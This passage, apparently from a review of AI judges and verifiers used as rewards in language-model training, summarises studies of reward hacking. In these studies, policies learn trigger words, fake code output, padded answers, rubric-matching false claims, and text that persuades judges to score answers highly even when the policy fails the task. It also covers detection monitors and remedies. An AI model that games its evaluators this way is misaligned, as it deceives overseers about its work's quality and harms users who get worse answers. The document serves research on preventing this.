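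*LemmaBench* (2026) had expert mathematicians review 44 proofs in research-level mathematics that a model judge had accepted. The experts agreed with the judge in 67% to 83% of cases, depending on which model had written the proofs.

AI judges can also grade as if a flawed question were correct. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes an algebra problem where the task is to prove a false statement. Some models "proved" it by falsely claiming that polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain, a kind of number system in which every ideal has a single generator. The human graders gave these proofs 0, but nearly every leading AI judge gave them 0.9 out of 1. In another case, a solver correctly pointed out that the problem was wrong, and a judge took off marks because the problem seemed to require a proof.

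### Formal proofs need no judge

A formal proof checker avoids these disagreements. Someone writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean or Isabelle, and a program checks whether every step follows from the rules. But the program rejects any proof with a gap, even if a mathematician would fill that gap without thinking.

Writing the formal version takes most of the computation. Huang and colleagues cite the Hilbert system, which needs hundreds of model calls and millions of tokens for an average Putnam problem. But formal methods were already strong in 2025. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems with formal proofs, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2 solved in ordinary language.

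Long proofs take far more work to formalize than olympiad problems. A team led by Georges Gonthier spent about six years formalizing the odd-order theorem, a central result about finite groups, and finished in 2012.

People or models still have to judge whether the formal theorem matches what the mathematician meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers. A formula copied carelessly from paper can therefore mean something different for small values, and Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. New definitions can also differ from what the mathematician meant. Still, comparing a short statement with its formal version is usually much easier than checking a long proof.

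*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, from August 2026, predicts that graders will keep working from ordinary language for most proofs until formal checking covers the breadth of research mathematics. In June 2026, mathematicians still graded the answers in First Proof, a test of AI on new research-level problems described in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). Formalization also can't determine whether a proof is clear or worth reading. The quality of the explanation of the blood-pressure tablets depends partly on whether it is clear to one particular patient, and nobody knows how to state that as a theorem.

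## What happens when a policy is trained against these judges

A judge that scores well on a fixed set of answers can do much worse as the reward in training, because the policy's answers change in response to its scores. Suppose a judge wrongly approves any explanation of the blood-pressure tablets that contains a certain phrase, and one explanation in a hundred contains it. On a benchmark, this flaw lowers the judge's accuracy by at most one percentage point. In training, the policy might write eight explanations that should all fail, including one with the phrase. GRPO reinforces that one, so the phrase becomes more common. After many updates, nearly every explanation contains the phrase, and the judge approves all of those that do.

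Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, caused this deliberately, using decimal sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They altered a correct checker to also accept any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy opened its answers with it and still did mostly sound arithmetic, but it stopped improving early because nearly every answer passed. When the word was "python", the policy learned to write imitation code with made-up output. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly", 0.6% for "python" and 85.6% for the correct checker in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies.

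The damage depended on how often the policy already produced the rewarded behaviour and how much more reward that behaviour earned than the alternatives. The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, and training could collapse even when the checker at first wrongly accepted very few answers.

### Equal agreement, unequal results

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap between test accuracy and training results in judges of open-ended answers. The team used scores from 0 to 9 given by a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the truth. Smaller judges learned to predict these scores, either directly or after reasoning. The team then trained policies on each judge's scores and had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement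 at chance level.

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, direct score | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14 billion, direct score, with rubrics from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Never became high |
| 8 billion, reasoning, first imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

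The second and fourth judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well, but the policies trained against them were very different. When the judge scored directly, using a larger one only delayed the decline, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

The policies in the last row had stopped doing what users asked, so the apparent success of reasoning judges there is misleading. The policies had learned to write text that persuaded the judge to give a high score anyway, and the researchers found this in all of the more than 100 outputs they read. The tactic still worked on gpt-oss-120b after they rewrote that judge's instructions to guard against it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests. On that benchmark, one policy with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

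The reasoning judges were trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so they probably shared its weaknesses. Those shared weaknesses can't explain why GPT-4.1 also overrated the policy's answers. A high score from a stronger judge is therefore weak evidence that a policy has improved, unless somebody also reads the answers.

### Credit for criteria that answers don't meet

Rubrics let researchers locate such errors criterion by criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field they ran the training twice, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (gpt-oss-120b), and changed nothing else.

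Three newer models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as reference verifiers and took no part in training. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with their majority verdict on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training verifier had just begun to credit, and measured how many of these credits all three reference models rejected. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 when the credit is new and $U_k$ is 1 when all three reject it, the share is

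$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k U_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

If an answer gains credit for criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the reference models all reject the first, then $E$ is 0.5.

With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The policy's reward kept rising while its score from the reference models levelled off. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under the weak verifier, so using a more capable policy didn't prevent the problem.

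Part of the rise may be arithmetic, because a policy that has stopped improving earns few new correct credits, so errors make up a larger share of the new ones. But the policy trained with the weak verifier also got worse on HealthBench. Its score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end, when it scored 0.316.

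The researchers had GPT-5.4 sort all 53,447 wrong credits by cause. The examples below are invented for the patient's question about her tablets.

| Failure | Share of wrong credits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A compound criterion is only partly met | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the damage done without symptoms and a warning about stopping, but the answer has only the first |
| The verifier takes implicit content as explicit | 34.6% | "Take one every morning" passes as a warning against skipping doses |
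| The match is too loose | 29.4% | "All medicines have side effects" passes as advice on what to do about them |

The verifiers were already instructed to reject a criterion if any part was missing. The weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the causes occurred in nearly the same proportions for both and hardly changed during training. Whichever verifier a developer uses, splitting compound criteria would probably help with wrong credits for partly met criteria.

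### What the rubric leaves out

Even a verifier that applies every criterion correctly can reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong verifier to the same model before training. The three reference models rated the trained policy better on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but rated the untrained one better on 78.4% when they judged without it.

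They also rated both policies from 1 to 7 on five qualities. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The science policy trained with the strong verifier came closest to matching its starting point, but it won only 37.6% of the comparisons without a rubric.

The way the rubrics were weighted may explain this. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something unwanted was absent. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers also grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.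 These are correlations, and the researchers didn't retrain with differently weighted rubrics to test the explanation.

The judges without a rubric are also models, and they may penalize a longer explanation that covers side effects when a patient might well accept it. The fall in factual correctness is harder to excuse, and it fits the earlier finding that policies trained on medical rubrics got worse on physicians' criteria for appropriateness.

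A stronger verifier can't fix this failure because it uses the same list of criteria. If the rubric for the tablets doesn't include a check that the stated risks are true, an explanation can gain points by adding a false risk that matches a criterion.

### Biases planted in a judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which of a judge's biases a policy is exploiting, or since when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which both are known. One model judges an answer by its rubric, and a second adds a bonus if the answer has a planted feature:

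$$r = r_{\text{rubric}} + \alpha b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. The team tried each one with a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical conversations from HealthBench and instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct.

The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. The team marked the start of hacking as the step when the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

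| Task and planted feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Hacking began at step | Detection agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

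The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers, with 1 meaning it was equally common in both. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, so training on the rubric initially discouraged it, and the policy took much longer to exploit the bonus. Within each dataset, hacking always started later when the ratio was lower. Six runs are too few to reliably predict when hacking will start, but a developer who sees none by step 400 can't assume that none will follow.

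Hacking also undid the benefit of training. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. Arena-Hard scores did not always reveal the damage. The policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3, although its score on an instruction-following test had fallen from 31.7 to 23.7.

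The detection agent is a language model that reads samples of answers, rubrics and total scores from different stages of training. It doesn't see the bonus separately. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a feature that may be earning undeserved reward, and searches for the step where that feature spread. Its six estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that looked at each step in isolation missed three of the six cases. The comparison covers only runs in which hacking occurred, so it doesn't measure false alarms. A planted feature is also easier to recognise than, say, a gradual drift towards unsupported medical claims.

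### Wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting

Judges can err by accepting bad answers or by rejecting good ones. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares the harm from these two errors on a task where a program can score the reasons for an answer exactly. In this task, a set of access rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action according to ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination. A program can work out which features determined the decision for each of the 124,416 possible combinations. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain decisions by naming the features that determined them.

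The true score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of named features that are necessary) and recall (the share of necessary features that the model named). If three features are necessary and the model names eight, including those three, its precision is 3/8, its recall is 1, and its score is 0.55.

The researchers then trained the model with various faulty verifiers while the exact program scored every attempt in the background. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs.

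| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 0.731 |
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Works from rules with one missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| A language model identifies the named features | 0.865 |
| Misreads each feature at random, 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature at random, 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 0.714 |
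| Checks recall only | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the named features suffice for the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

The last verifier can't penalise padding, because naming every feature always suffices. The model learned to name about eight features when three would have been enough. In the first of the two runs, this verifier gave the explanations a score of 0.940, when their true score was 0.667. With the verifier that checked only the decision, nearly every attempt got the decision right, so 137 of 150 training steps had no differences in reward to learn from.

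To compare the two directions of error, the researchers measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations ($s$) and what fraction of training steps had any differences in reward ($u$). The true score lost, compared with exact training, was roughly

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

with $\beta = 1.81$ for verifiers that scored too high on average and 0.77 for those that scored too low. With $s = 0.2$ and $u = 0.6$, the predicted loss is 0.22 for the generous verifier and 0.09 for the strict one. Excessive generosity was therefore 2.3 times as harmful for the same amount of misranking. In a replication with different software and hardware, the ratio was 3.2, but with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The damage from the padding verifier was also much smaller there, between 0.02 and 0.10 instead of 0.22, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

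The asymmetry probably arises because the policy can learn to repeat a wrongly accepted answer, whereas wrongly rejecting an answer mostly just loses a chance to learn from it. When Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected correct answers in a certain format, the policy dropped the format and still learned the arithmetic.

Strictness can still do harm. The 15% random misreadings counted as too strict, but did about as much damage as the padding verifier because they misranked explanations at every step. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite an experiment on GSM8K in which random wrong rejections did more harm than random wrong acceptances. The evidence suggests that wrong acceptances are worse when a policy can learn to cause them, but it is mixed for random errors.

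Models that score individual steps can have the same weakness. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (*Reward Under Attack*, 2026) trained small policies on competition problems, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. The policies reached rewards close to the maximum while their accuracy stayed below 4%. Policies of that size could solve hardly any of these problems before training, so the low accuracy is less striking than the high reward. The process reward models in the study output only numbers, so the result may not apply to step judges that write out their reasoning.

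### When training tolerates a faulty verifier

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found that faulty verifiers do surprisingly little harm. They trained policies of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial rubrics, using a range of models as verifiers. Three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored the trained policies on held-out tasks.

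Gemma 4 26B, a small open model from Google, was one of the best verifiers. Policies trained with it scored on average 1 percentage point below those trained with the best verifier for each test. Grading 1,000 HealthBench tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus. An even cheaper selection rule left an average gap of 2.7 points, and 6.2 points on one HealthBench test. The researchers chose Gemma after seeing the results, so another developer couldn't count on picking an equally good verifier in advance.

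A verifier's agreement with the expensive models was a poor guide to whether to use it. On hard HealthBench tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had almost the same agreement score (an F1 of 0.76). Training with Gemma produced one of the best policies, while the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Qwen3 8B was worse than before training.

This conflicts less with Mahmoud and colleagues' results than the title suggests. A cheap verifier isn't necessarily a weak one, and both teams found that weak verifiers can do harm. The teams also measured success differently. Plesner and colleagues' expensive judges scored policies with the same kind of rubric used in training, so "good enough" here means good enough to raise rubric scores. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy had also improved by that measure, and its loss of quality appeared only when judges assessed its answers without the rubric.

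Errors also differ in whether a policy can learn from them. In an earlier study, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a policy to write short programs and corrupted the test results at random. Reversing the results for a whole group of rollouts 20% of the time cost less than 1 point on average, and doing so 30% of the time cost about 2. If $A$ is the correct advantage and $p$ the probability of a reversal, the average advantage is

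$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At $p = 0.3$, the policy still learns in the right direction on average, but the learning signal is 40% as strong as it would be without errors. The policy can't exploit the errors, because nothing it writes makes them more likely. Reversing the results of individual rollouts did more harm, even at a 10% rate, because it changes which rollout in a group looks best. Replacing the tests with a language model that predicted their results lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model and to 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

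According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), when a verifier's errors are random, learning goes in the right direction as long as the verifier accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. The difference between these shares is $J$, so a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has $J = 0.6$. But the rule assumes that the shares stay fixed. Egashira and colleagues' policy could make the checker accept any wrong answer by using the word "python", which drives $J$ towards zero however high it was at the start.

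Real errors aren't always as easy for a policy to exploit as that word. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on programming problems whose tests let some faulty programs through. The share of reward going to such programs did not grow during training, apparently because the policy found no general way to produce them. In the studies they surveyed, Gupta and Joshi likewise distinguish random errors, which mostly slow learning, from wrong acceptances that a policy can learn to trigger, which lead to a plateau or collapse.

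Some of the remaining disagreement comes from how long each study trained its policies. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak verifier looked adequate on HealthBench until step 200. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, scores rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps, as the policies found ways to get high scores from the judge. Stopping earlier would have made the training look healthier in both cases.

### Stronger verifiers and early stopping

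A stronger verifier is the best-supported remedy for wrong credits. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, it cut them to about a seventh and roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine, though the untrained model still won when answers were compared without a rubric. Occasional access to a perfect checker has limited benefit. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues had to use the correct checker every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

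A developer can also stop training before the answers get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then compare how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the rubric. As the policy learns the rubric's criteria, the two probabilities move closer together. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped closing midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the reference models' scores, while the training reward kept rising to the end. The signal depends on the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric is incomplete.

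### Changing the criteria during training

A policy has less chance to exploit a fixed list of criteria if the list keeps changing. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random 30% or 50% of the criteria during training. All the rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same reduced list, so GRPO still compares them fairly. In tests with policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this reduced hacking without a measurable loss on the tasks used in training. It also kept the policies' answers more varied, whereas ordinary training pushed them towards a template. The method adds little overhead, but it can't add criteria missing from the original list.

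Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, start with a single criterion and add another every 100 steps. The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. For each criterion, it compares every rollout with every other, and a rollout's score is the share of comparisons it wins. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. With $k$ criteria, the reward is

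$$R = \frac{1}{2}R_k + \frac{1}{2(k-1)}\sum_{m=1}^{k-1} R_m$$

Suppose one of eight stories wins six of its seven comparisons on the newest criterion, two on one earlier criterion, and three on the other. Its reward is $\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{6}{7} + \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{2}{7}+\frac{3}{7}\right)$, or about 0.61.

Human readers preferred the trained policy's stories to those of the starting model 70.5% of the time. On FictionBench, a creative-writing test with GPT-5.2 as the judge, it won 73.9% of comparisons with the starting model, while a policy trained on absolute scores from a fixed rubric won 57.5%. The first policy was still improving after 1,000 steps, but the fixed-rubric policy levelled off within a few hundred. On HealthBench, the method improved on the starting model by 14.6% on the full set and 25.4% on the consensus subset, more than any other training method tested. Its advantage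 over the fixed-rubric policy was small on a second writing benchmark, where the two scored 80.9 and 80.3.

Motwani and colleagues argue that comparisons are harder to exploit than absolute scores because the policy's own answers set a standard that rises as they improve. But when Liu and colleagues trained a policy with a pairwise reasoning judge, it too learned to persuade the judge without answering well, and it reached 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing. Their pairwise training took about six times as long as training with separate scores. In Rubric Curriculum RL, each new criterion adds more judging.

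The curriculum also takes its criteria from a list written before training starts. It can stop a policy from over-optimising "explains the risks clearly" by adding "is easy to follow" 100 steps later. But if the list doesn't include the accuracy of the medical claims, no later stage of training will reward accuracy.
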